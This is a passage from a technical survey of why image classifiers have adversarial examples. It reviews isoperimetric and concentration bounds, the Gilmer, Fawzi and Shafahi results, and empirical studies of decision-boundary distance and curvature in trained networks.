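The averaging also removes thin regions whose label is correct. Lange and colleagues give the example of a band between two parallel planes that are r/100 apart. With noise at σ = r, a point in the middle of the band stays inside it with probability 0.4%, so the vote gives the whole band the wrong label. A linear classifier has no such regions, so smoothing leaves it unchanged. In general, if the boundary volume is at most Kr at every distance r, smoothing at scale σ introduces an error of about Kσ. Keeping this error below ε requires σ to be at most about ε/K, which may be too small to remove islands that are dangerous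 at distance r.

Their algorithm therefore builds robustness into the fitting step. It fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a, which stands for distance, and requires Q to change at least as fast with a as in any direction of x. If this holds everywhere, the values of Q(·, 0) within distance r of x all lie between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). The algorithm keeps this interval short on average, so few points are near a boundary when it converts the polynomial into labels using random thresholds. The full algorithm relaxes the requirement on Q slightly and smooths Q to compensate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, proposed the extra coordinate.

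The resulting classifier has a boundary volume of at most a constant times Kr, and its error rate is within ε of the lowest achievable by any classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every distance. In this setting, robustness therefore need not reduce accuracy if we accept that constant factor in the boundary volume. When Kr is at most about ε, the running time is roughly n to the power K²/ε², which is close to the best known lower bound for a broad family of algorithms. For n = 3,072, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest.

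## Does the argument extend from noisy images to natural ones?

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to noisy copies of a single picture. Several groups have applied the same reasoning to natural pictures by replacing the Gaussian distribution around one picture with the distribution that test pictures come from. The probability of the error set E then becomes the ordinary test error rate. If a similar inequality held for that distribution, a classifier with a 1% test error rate would have errors close to most natural pictures, whatever the shape of its boundary.

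No such inequality can hold for every data distribution. Suppose 1% of pictures form a tight cluster far from the rest. If a classifier mislabels every picture in that cluster and no others, the remaining 99% are far from any error. Each theorem therefore must assume something about the distribution.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) chose artificial data for which they could prove a bound in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. All points on each sphere are equally likely.

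As in the proof of the Gaussian theorem, the coordinates of a random point on the inner sphere are nearly Gaussian, and caps have the smallest enlargements among sets of the same size. The formula for noise therefore also applies to the sphere, with σ = 1/√n. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. For the limit to reach 0.3, the gap between the spheres, the error rate must fall to about 10⁻¹¹.

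Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points. They then ran PGD from random points, moving the result back onto the sphere after every step so that the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

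They also trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets of various sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum, which is the average distance to a cap of the same probability.

Adversarial examples were not inevitable on these data, however. One of the three designs squares the values in its hidden layer, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid. The network labels every point correctly if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres. It did fit after training on 50 million different points, so the network had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, the ellipsoid was too long or too short along most of its 500 axes, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the faults cancel. The network mislabels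 only points that lie unusually far along the faulty axes, and random points are almost never found there.

Gilmer and colleagues found that the bound does not carry over to handwritten digits. They built a half-space that faces the direction in which MNIST digits vary most and contains 1% of the digits. The average distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. Errors on MNIST can therefore be about five times as far away as this network's were. The direction of the half-space matters because MNIST digits vary far more in some directions than in others. It would make little difference on a sphere, where the data vary equally in all directions.

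### Pictures generated from Gaussian variables

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, called a latent point, into an image. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving a latent point by some distance moves the image by at most a constant L times that distance.

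Any classifier of pictures also divides the latent points by label, and these points are exactly Gaussian. Suppose there are K equally common labels. For each label, the latent points with any other label form a set of probability 1 − 1/K. Applying the isoperimetric inequality to all K of these sets gives

share of pictures within η of a label change ≥ K[Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + η/L) − (1 − 1/K)].

At least 68% of pictures are within L of a picture with another label when there are two labels, and at least 89% are when there are ten. If we scale the pictures so that their typical length is √d, L is relatively small when it is much less than √d.

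This theorem limits the distance to a change of label, so unlike the theorem about spheres, it applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes, and to people. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, no smooth generator with many latent dimensions can describe natural pictures. The theorem therefore cannot show on its own that robust image classification is impossible, because its assumption about pictures may be wrong.

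They tested the bound on pictures from DCGAN, an early neural-network generator with 100 latent dimensions. The table gives the distance within which the label changed for a quarter of the generated pictures, divided by the average length of a picture or latent point. The classifiers are Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

| Where the change is made | Theoretical maximum | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
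|---|---|---|---|
| Latent points | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| Pictures, staying within the generator's output | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Pictures, any perturbation | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |

The maximum is only about five times the measured distances for latent points, but for arbitrary perturbations of images it is 500 times the measured distance for the ordinary network and 50 times for the adversarially trained one. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, the maximum was 0.36 and the best of three networks reached 0.014. Part of the gap may come from the estimate of L, which has to cover the directions in which the generator changes fastest. Still, the bound is too loose to explain most of the observed vulnerability.

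Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi also proved that a classifier can keep the distances in the last two rows of the table within a factor of two of each other. It does this by replacing its input with the nearest picture that the generator can produce and labeling that picture instead. An attacker using arbitrary perturbations must then move the input at least half as far as an attacker restricted to the generator's output. For the ordinary network, the two measured distances differ by a factor of 30.

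The same setting could explain why one perturbation often fools several networks. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of generated pictures and neither gives any label to more than 49% of them. Then, for at least 81% of pictures, some perturbation of length at most 2L changes both classifiers' labels.

### Pictures spread through a cube

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. It assumes only that the probability density of each class has a finite maximum U, and makes no assumption about a generator. U is 1 for images spread evenly through the cube, and it is larger for classes that are more tightly packed.

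Their inequality for the cube follows from the Gaussian one. Applying Φ to every coordinate of a standard Gaussian point gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube. This mapping shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, because the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π). If a set fills half of the cube, the points within ε of it therefore fill at least a fraction Φ(√(2π)ε) of the cube.

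Now take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. The points with other labels fill at least the other half, so few points with the right label are farther than ε from all of them. Multiplying the volume of these safe points by the maximum density U gives the result. With probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random picture of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of a different label. (Shafahi and colleagues print 2π instead of π in the exponent of their theorem, but their own inequality for the cube gives π.) If U = 1, this covers 99.3% of pictures at ε = 1, in any number of dimensions.

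For real pictures, U may be extremely large. Consider a class of dark CIFAR-10-sized pictures in which every value is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. Its density is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the bound reaches 99% only at ε = 26.0, which is enough to change every value by nearly half of the full brightness range. This is not just a weakness of the proof, because dark pictures can be far from a classifier's boundary. A classifier that gives this class's label to every picture with an average brightness below 0.5 assigns it to exactly half of the cube, and a typical dark picture is 13.9 from the boundary.

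Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to show that the number of pixels does not by itself determine how vulnerable classifiers must be. Replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels gives the same digit b² times as many dimensions. They proved that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier becomes exactly b times as long, as does the image itself, so the ratio between them stays the same. Adversarially trained networks followed this scaling on digits 28, 56 and 112 pixels wide. Networks without adversarial training became more vulnerable as the digits grew, which must be a failure of training because the limit relative to image size had not changed.

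CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, even though the two kinds of image have nearly the same dimension. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which would lower U, the maximum density of a class's pictures. They did not measure U, and they note that the exact properties of real image distributions are impossible to know. If the pictures of a class lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite and the bound becomes useless. Adding a little random noise to every pixel restores the bound, but only for the noisy pictures.

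### Any concentrated distribution

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that the argument needs no exact isoperimetric theorem. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the data, and suppose that for any set containing at least half of the data, more than 99% of the data lie within b of the set. Then at least half of the data lie within b of an error. Otherwise, more than half of the data would be farther than b from every error. More than 99% of the data would then lie within b of those points, including some of the errors, which is a contradiction. Applying the assumption again, to the set of points within b of an error, shows that more than 99% of the data lie within 2b of an error.

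Similar bounds hold for some distributions for which nobody knows which sets have the smallest enlargements. For example, suppose the values in a picture are independent and each can have any distribution. If a classifier has a 1% error rate on such pictures of CIFAR-10 size, an inequality proved by Talagrand implies that at least half of them can be turned into pictures it misclassifies by changing at most 128 of their 3,072 values. Natural pictures don't meet the independence condition, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

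*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) used an assumption that allows correlations. It requires that a class's data distribution can be turned into any statistically similar distribution by moving probability only a short distance. The root-mean-square distance moved must be at most σ√(2D), where D is the relative entropy between the two distributions, a measure of how easily they can be told apart from samples. Gaussian distributions satisfy this, with σ as the standard deviation in the most variable direction. So do uniform distributions on spheres and the outputs of smooth generators, so one theorem covers the earlier settings.

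If the classifier's error rate on the class is μ, robust accuracy falls rapidly once the permitted perturbation exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/μ)). For μ = 1%, this threshold is 3.03σ, and at most half of the class can be robust to perturbations of 4.21σ. The exact theorem for Gaussian data reduces the latter distance to 2.33σ, so the more general result gives a distance less than twice as large.

Dohmatob also states that the threshold is smaller by a factor of √n for ℓ∞ perturbations. That cannot be right in general, because if a classifier uses only one pixel, the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest error is as large as the ℓ2 distance. Shafahi and colleagues found it harder to prove vulnerability to ℓ∞ perturbations in the cube, and concluded that the difficulty is inherent.

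Dohmatob trained a small network on MNIST as evidence that the theory applies to real data. The network's accuracy fell slowly at first as the ℓ∞ limit grew, and then collapsed, as the theorem predicts. But a network can collapse this way even if the same data would allow a robust classifier. Finding out whether the data make the collapse unavoidable requires measuring the data themselves.

### How concentrated are real pictures?

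Data are not concentrated if even one set contains a given share of the images and has few others nearby. A classifier that erred exactly on that set would be robust. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to search for such sets and checked them on images not used in the search.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, enclosed each cluster in a box, and counted everything outside the boxes as an error. For ℓ2 perturbations, they built the error set from balls centred on training images. They proved that the best such sets approach the true optimum as the number of images and the number of boxes or balls grow together. Their search may not have found the best sets, so each result is only an upper estimate of the error rate that concentration makes unavoidable.

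Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. They searched for half-spaces that face directions in which the pictures vary a lot, because these are optimal for Gaussian data under ℓ2 distance. On artificial Gaussian data, where the theorem gives the right answer, their search came within 0.05 percentage points of it for sets containing half of the data, whereas the method with boxes had found nothing useful there.

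The table compares these sets with trained networks. Each cell gives the error rate without perturbations, then the error rate when an attacker may perturb every picture up to the limit. The networks are by Mądry and colleagues, except the one in the ℓ2 row, which is by Schott and colleagues.

| Pictures and limit | Sets of Mahloujifar and colleagues | Half-spaces of Prescott and colleagues | Trained network |
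|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 12.70% → 52.96% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | not measured | 1.00% → 20.00% |

The search with half-spaces showed that attacks need not raise the error rate on MNIST by more than about half a percentage point. The MNIST network had looked close to the best possible only because the earlier search used boxes. On CIFAR-10, attacks added 40 percentage points to the network's error rate. The boxes had already shown that concentration could force no more than about 15 of these, and the half-spaces lower that maximum to about one point for a classifier with an error rate near 5%. Even with an attack limit of 16/255, twice the usual one, the error rate of the best half-space rose only to 7.34%.

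Concentration of the data therefore cannot explain why these networks are vulnerable. The networks date from 2018, but the conclusion does not depend on how robust later networks have become, because the half-spaces describe the data. The conclusion also does not affect the result for noisy images, because the noise around each image is Gaussian by construction.

### Errors that a classifier would actually make

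For example, a half-space of unusually bright pictures could be far from most other pictures, but no sensible classifier would misclassify exactly those. Both groups point out that their sets show only that a robust classifier with a given error rate exists, and that a learning algorithm may be unable to find one.

Zhang and Evans took up this weakness in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), arguing that concentration alone is the wrong measure because it ignores the labels. Trained networks tend to make mistakes on pictures with high label uncertainty, meaning pictures that people also find hard to label. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only sets whose average label uncertainty is above some threshold. Searching fewer sets can only make the estimated limit on robustness stricter.

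The new estimates depend on how well we know what people would answer. A larger collection of pictures does not remove errors in the estimated human answers, and the effect of these errors on the threshold is inversely proportional to the size of the set. For a set with 5% of the pictures, the effect is 20 times the average error in the answers. The restriction makes the limits more realistic, but they now apply only to classifiers whose mistakes resemble those of current networks, rather than to every classifier.

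Classes that lie close together could also force a classifier to fail under attack, even if it makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. A method by Bhagoji and colleagues, which Dohmatob extended in a 2020 paper, calculates a minimum error rate under attack that holds for every classifier. It takes two equally common classes and pairs as many pictures of one as possible with pictures of the other that are at most 2ε away. An attacker who can change a picture by up to ε can turn both pictures of a pair into the picture halfway between them, and any classifier must then get one of the two wrong. If 10% of the pictures in each class have a partner, the error rate under attack is at least 5%. Prescott and colleagues report that for ℓ∞ perturbations of real pictures, the bounds of Bhagoji and colleagues are close to zero, so the closeness of the classes does not explain the vulnerability either.

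### Isoperimetry without concentrated pictures

In 2025, Amit Daniely used an isoperimetric inequality to prove that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, with no assumption about how pictures are distributed. His proof divides the input into blocks of d numbers and applies the same rotation to every block. If the weights of the first layer are random and Gaussian, rotating the input has the same statistical effect as drawing new weights. The set of all rotations in d dimensions is highly concentrated, so if each of two labels occurs for a non-negligible share of the rotations, almost every rotation is close to one that gives the other label. Switching to that nearby rotation changes the input by only order 1/√d of its length.

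This result extends earlier ones for random networks without convolutions. It shows that adversarial examples can arise from a network's structure before any training. But training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the proof does not carry over to trained networks.

In their law of robustness, published in 2021, Bubeck and Sellke assume that the data satisfy an isoperimetric inequality and derive from it how large a robust network has to be. Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters fits m training examples in n dimensions, including the random part of their labels. On concentrated data, the outputs of any one function with limited steepness L stay close to their average, so the chance that it matches the random part of all m labels is roughly exp(−mn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so one of them can fit the labels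 only if p is at least about mn/L², ignoring constants and logarithms. The model therefore needs about mn parameters to keep L moderate, whereas m are enough to fit the labels if L can be large. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, mn is about 150 million. Having that many parameters does not guarantee robustness, and the measurements of Prescott and colleagues give reason to doubt that raw pictures are as concentrated as the law requires.

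## Measurements on trained image classifiers

When Gaussian noise is added to a single image, the noise distribution is known, so the only unknown is the error set, meaning the inputs that the network misclassifies. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to this set from both the clean image and noisy copies of it. The isoperimetric bound is proven for the noisy copies, but the formula for the clean image is only a prediction because it assumes that the error set has a flat boundary.

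The measurements cover five networks. Three classify CIFAR-10 images: one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained on noisy images. The other two are versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, one trained normally and one on noisy images. The noise scale in training varied at random between 0 and 0.4.

### From the clean input to the nearest error

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise scale at which the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. They then ran PGD from the clean image and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. If the decision boundary is flat, that distance should be 2.33 times the noise scale.

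Ford and colleagues put the pictures into groups of 50 and plotted the median of each quantity for each group. Most groups lay close to the predicted line, and they concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than we would expect from a network's errors in noise. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted.

PGD searched only within a distance of 1, so no recorded distance exceeds 1. The predicted line reaches 1 at σ = 0.43, so for pictures with a larger σ, the recorded distance falls below the line even if the boundary is flat. The cut-off cannot explain why the adversarially trained network lay above the line, and it may have reduced the measured difference.

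The bigger uncertainty is that PGD gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. A better search could only move the pictures' points down, either towards the line or away from it. If it found errors at a tenth of the distance, adversarial examples would be much closer than the noise error rate explains, and the conclusion would be wrong. For the same reason, a picture may lie above the line either because its boundary curves around the clean input or because PGD missed a closer error.

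### Slices through the error set

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of the input space, coloured by the label the network assigns to each point. Each of the main slices passes through a clean input, an error found with random noise and an error found with PGD. In the two slices they discuss most, both errors lie in the same connected region, whose edge looks straight. The PGD error differs from the other errors in the region only in being closer to the clean input.

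The next table compares the distances for these two pictures and a third, whose random errors were averaged to find the direction of the boundary.

| Picture | Noise scale σ | Noise error rate | Flat-boundary prediction | Error found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, errors labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, all errors | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda, errors labelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.189 |

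The first row corrects an inconsistency in the paper by Ford and colleagues. They print a predicted distance of 0.081 for this picture, but their formula gives 0.11 for the printed error rate of 0.21%. A distance of 0.081 would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so either the printed distance or the printed error rate is probably a mistake. The PGD error is 1.4 times as far away as predicted if the error rate is 0.21%, and twice as far if it is 2.1%.

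The prediction is too high or too low by up to a factor of two in these examples. That is still close compared with the length of the noise, which is 14 times the PGD distance in the first row, 23 times in the second and about 160 times in the third.

The panda result also depends on which errors we count. The closest error PGD found, at a distance of 0.024, has the label "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the boundary were flat at that distance, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri" at σ = 0.08. Ford and colleagues give the noise error rate only for "miniature poodle", so we cannot check their closest error against the formula.

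The network's confidence changes abruptly near the boundary. For the picture in the second row, the network gave the correct label a probability of 99.9995% at the clean input. At the PGD error, 0.12 away, it gave a wrong label a probability of 61.4%. Another step of 0.07 in the same direction raised the wrong label's probability to 99%.

Some slices don't look like half-spaces. In one, the PGD error and the random error have different wrong labels, so at least two boundaries lie near the clean input. Another slice covers a much larger area and includes an unrelated test picture that the network mislabels "elephant". It also includes an altered version of the original picture that looks similar to the original but is farther from it than the unrelated picture is. The network labels this version "elephant" too, and both pictures lie in the same connected region. Ford and colleagues infer that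 a defence against every change that preserves what a picture shows would have to remove errors at distances comparable to those between unrelated pictures.

### From noisy points to the nearest error

For the test on noisy points, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and ran PGD for 200 steps from every copy. They compared the median distance to an error with −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the upper limit from the isoperimetric inequality. In all five networks, they found the medians "already close to optimal".

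The inequality holds for every error set, so this result cannot confirm or refute it. The result can only show how close a network comes to the limit, and it does so imperfectly because PGD may miss the nearest errors. Suppose a picture has a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, so the limit is 0.233, and PGD gives a median of 0.2. The true median could be 0.2, which would make the error set nearly as favourable as a half-space, or it could be 0.05 if PGD missed most of the nearest errors. "Close to optimal" therefore means that PGD found no errors much closer than the limit.

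The bound provides one check on the attack that the test on clean inputs lacks. A PGD median above the limit would prove that PGD had missed closer errors. A median just below the limit passes this check but does not prove that the search was thorough.

"Optimal" also means optimal only among networks with the same error rate in noise. If a network errs often in noise, it can be optimal even though half of the noisy points lie very close to an error. When a network is near the limit, its errors can get farther from noisy points only if it makes fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training moved errors farther from noisy points in their CIFAR-10 networks mainly because it reduced the number of errors in noise.

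A high average error rate in noise could come from just a few pictures, so Ford and colleagues checked individual test pictures for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the pictures, the network misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. At least half of the noisy copies of each of these pictures lie within a distance of 0.31 of an input that the network misclassifies, even though it was trained on such noise.

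### Random perturbations longer than the attack

Sutton and colleagues started from the attack instead of the noise error rate. They trained a separate small network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and a collection of German traffic signs, and also used two existing ImageNet networks. For each picture on which a gradient-based attack could fool the network, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball. The ball's radius was a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest perturbation in the attack's direction that fooled the network. Nearly all the random perturbations were close to the maximum length.

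The table gives results for test images, with medians over pairs of classes for the three small datasets. A random search counts as successful if at least one of its 2,000 perturbations causes an error. The last column gives the success rate expected for a flat boundary at the attack's distance, calculated from the volume of the ball beyond it.

| Pictures and network | Fooled by the attack | Random, up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times | Flat boundary, up to 10 times |
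|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST pairs | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99% |
| Traffic sign pairs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% | practically 0 |

The percentages for random perturbations cover only pictures on which the attack had fooled the classifier. The gap between random and adversarial perturbations is widest for the largest pictures, but the flat-boundary prediction fails badly. For CIFAR-10, it gives a single random perturbation a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ of crossing the boundary, so 2,000 tries per picture should succeed on about one picture in 36,000, whereas they succeeded on two in five.

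One explanation is that the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. A flat boundary would have to lie at about 0.61 times the attack's distance for 2,000 random tries to have an even chance of finding an error on a CIFAR-10 picture. That would not be a large mistake for an attack, since one that follows a straight line 52° off the shortest route meets a flat boundary at 1/0.61 times the true distance.

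The same correction cannot account for all the figures. If the boundary lay at 0.61 times the attack's distance for every CIFAR-10 picture, random perturbations up to five times as long as the attack's would almost never succeed, yet they succeeded on 2.6% of the pictures. For those pictures, the boundary would have to lie at about 0.3 times the attack's distance. For the 2.5% of ImageNet pictures on which random perturbations succeeded, it would have to lie at less than a tenth of the attack's distance. Errors in the attack could therefore explain all the figures only if the attack were fairly accurate on most pictures and very inaccurate on a few.

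A boundary that curves around the clean input could produce the same excess. For CIFAR-10, an average radius of curvature of about 130 times the attack's distance would give an even chance that at least one of 2,000 random perturbations crosses the boundary at ten times the attack's distance. For ImageNet, the radius would have to be about 55 times the attack's distance. ImageNet's 999 wrong labels allow up to 999 boundaries, but this makes no real difference because the chance of crossing one flat boundary at the attack's distance is below 10⁻³²⁸.

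Fashion MNIST departs from the prediction in the other direction. Its pictures have only 784 dimensions, so a flat boundary would give about five errors in 2,000 tries, and random search should succeed on 99% of the pictures, but it succeeded on only 57%. An overestimated attack distance cannot explain this, because a closer flat boundary would cause even more errors. For roughly two fifths of the pictures, the error set must fill much less of the surrounding space than a half-space at the same distance would.

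Strong noise may push a two-class network towards the same label whatever the picture shows, which could explain both the excess and the shortfall. The network would then classify pictures of that class correctly under almost any random perturbation, but often misclassify pictures of the other class. Success rates of 36% to 57% on the three small collections would fit this pattern, but only results broken down by class could confirm it.

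### Between random noise and the attack direction

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks* (Rossolini, 2026) compared adversarial attacks with random search on ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The search tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per picture, with the same ℓ∞ size as the attacks, and succeeded if any one of them caused an error. It still succeeded on far fewer pictures than the attacks did, except when the permitted perturbation was large.

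Even if the boundary is flat, 700,000 perturbations without an error show only, at 95% confidence, that the boundary is at least 4.45 standard deviations of the noise away. For noise that is equally strong in all directions, this distance is 8% of the noise's length on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on ImageNet.

Rossolini then measured how often networks err on perturbations between random noise and a successful attack. The method multiplies a unit vector in the attack's direction by a number k, adds standard Gaussian noise, and rescales the sum to the attack's length. It then checks whether the network errs on the perturbed picture. Repeating this 256 times per picture gives an error rate, which Rossolini calls the "directional perturbation risk". The perturbation is pure noise at k = 0 and approaches the attack as k grows.

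Rossolini's reference value for k is the fourth root of the number of dimensions, about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. At these values the noise still dominates. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with attacks of ℓ2 length up to 2. The last attack, Rossolini's own, averages gradients over noisy versions of the current perturbation to favour directions surrounded by many errors. The last column is a conversion explained below.

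| Attack | Pictures fooled by the attack | Average risk at the reference k | k at which the average risk reaches 25% | Equivalent flat-boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 6.9% | 56 | 0.29 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 88.3% | 20.0% | 25 | 0.13 |
| Noise-averaged attack | 97.3% | 26.6% | 19 | 0.10 |

The PGD attack makes the classifier err on every picture, but perturbations only slightly aligned with the PGD direction rarely cause errors. Rossolini concludes that PGD mainly exploits "extremely narrow angular neighborhoods" and that its success is a poor measure of the risk from random noise.

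The second conclusion is sound, but the first does not follow, because errors that filled a half-space would give the same result. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 0.2 from the picture. Every perturbation of length 2 within 84° of the shortest route to the boundary then causes an error, and this range covers almost half of all possible angles. Yet at the reference k, a perturbation makes an angle of about 87° with the attack, and its chance of causing an error is below 10⁻⁸⁰. A low risk at small k is therefore no evidence that the errors lie in a narrow corner.

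If the boundaries are flat, the risk can be converted into distances. At a given k, a perturbation of length 2 moves a picture about 2k/√(n + k²) in the attack's direction, with a standard deviation of only 0.005. Nearly all perturbations of a picture cause errors if its boundary in that direction is closer than this distance, and almost none do if it is farther away. The average risk is therefore roughly the share of pictures with a closer boundary. By this estimate, a quarter of the pictures have an error within 0.29 in PGD's direction, and a quarter have one within 0.10 in the noise-averaged attack's direction.

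The factor of three between these distances shows how far off PGD's direction can be when the permitted perturbations are much longer than necessary. PGD maximises the loss within the permitted ball rather than finding the nearest error. The figures are similar for a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with attacks of length 1, at 0.24 for PGD and 0.07 for the best noise-averaged attack. If the attack used by Sutton and colleagues had the same weakness, an overestimate of this size would more than explain the typical excess of random errors they found on CIFAR-10. This is a guess, because their attack and networks were different.

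Rossolini also compared the risk with the network's confidence in the clean picture. At k = 5, the pictures with a risk near 100% were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence. As k grew, pictures classified with higher confidence also reached a risk near 100%. We would expect this if the boundary were flat, since small values of k reach only boundaries very close to the picture, where confidence is usually low.

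### Distance and curvature around clean inputs

Measuring the boundary can help decide between overestimated distances and curvature as explanations. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly. They first searched for the nearest error with an attack that penalises the length of the perturbation. They then searched for the nearest error in a direction perpendicular to all those already found, and repeated this until they had 50 directions.

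The next table shows how many of the 100 pictures had an error within a given distance, for two ResNet-50 networks. The counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report at each distance.

| Distance | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
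| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the median distance to the nearest error is slightly above 0.1, similar to the 0.12 and 0.159 that Ford and colleagues found for individual pictures with PGD. Adversarial training raises the median to between 0.5 and 1. If both networks had flat boundaries, the ordinary one would reach a 1% error rate in Gaussian noise at about σ = 0.04, and the adversarially trained one at between 0.2 and 0.4. Paiton and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they did not measure errors in noise.

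If the boundary were a single plane, ten perpendicular directions could all cross it, but at least one would have to travel at least √10, or about 3.16, times the shortest distance. In 54 of the 100 pictures, the first error found for the ordinary network was more than 0.1 away, so the tenth should have been more than 0.316 away. The tenth was more than 0.25 away in only 11 pictures. So in at least 43 pictures, either the attack missed a nearer error or the boundary is not a single plane.

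Having several nearly flat boundaries around a picture, rather than one, changes the flat formula's prediction only a little. Each CIFAR-10 picture has nine possible wrong labels, each with its own boundary, and Paiton and colleagues found errors with several different labels around most pictures. If nine boundaries share a 1% error rate equally, each accounts for 0.11% of the noisy points and lies 3.06σ from the picture instead of 2.33σ. The nearest error is then 31% farther away than the formula predicts.

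Paiton and colleagues also drew random directions within the space spanned by the 50 perpendicular ones and found that the boundary stayed close in those directions too, so the errors do not lie in isolated pockets. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. Two network designs gave similar results, while the training method mattered much more.

To measure curvature, they calculated how the boundary bends in every direction at a given point. This requires smooth networks, so they replaced the usual ReLU units with a smooth alternative, which barely affected accuracy. They also tested their formula on spheres, whose curvature is known. The formula was correct, while two from earlier studies were wrong, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

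At every point examined, the decision boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. Near clean images, the average curvature of the ordinary network's boundary tended to be negative. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to those images.

What this implies for the half-space model depends on what "negative" means. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as a boundary "bowing inward" towards the picture, which could mean that the boundary wraps around the picture or that the errors bulge towards it. They add that the boundary point nearest to the picture can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature is larger than the distance to the picture. This is true of a boundary that wraps around the picture, because with a smaller radius another boundary point would be closer. The restriction does not apply to errors that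 bulge towards the picture, so negative curvature most likely means that the errors bulge.

If that reading is right, noise around a clean input should cause errors less often than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance. Equivalently, an ordinary network's nearest error should be closer than the formula predicts from its error rate in noise. The persistence measurements of Bell and colleagues also suggest this.

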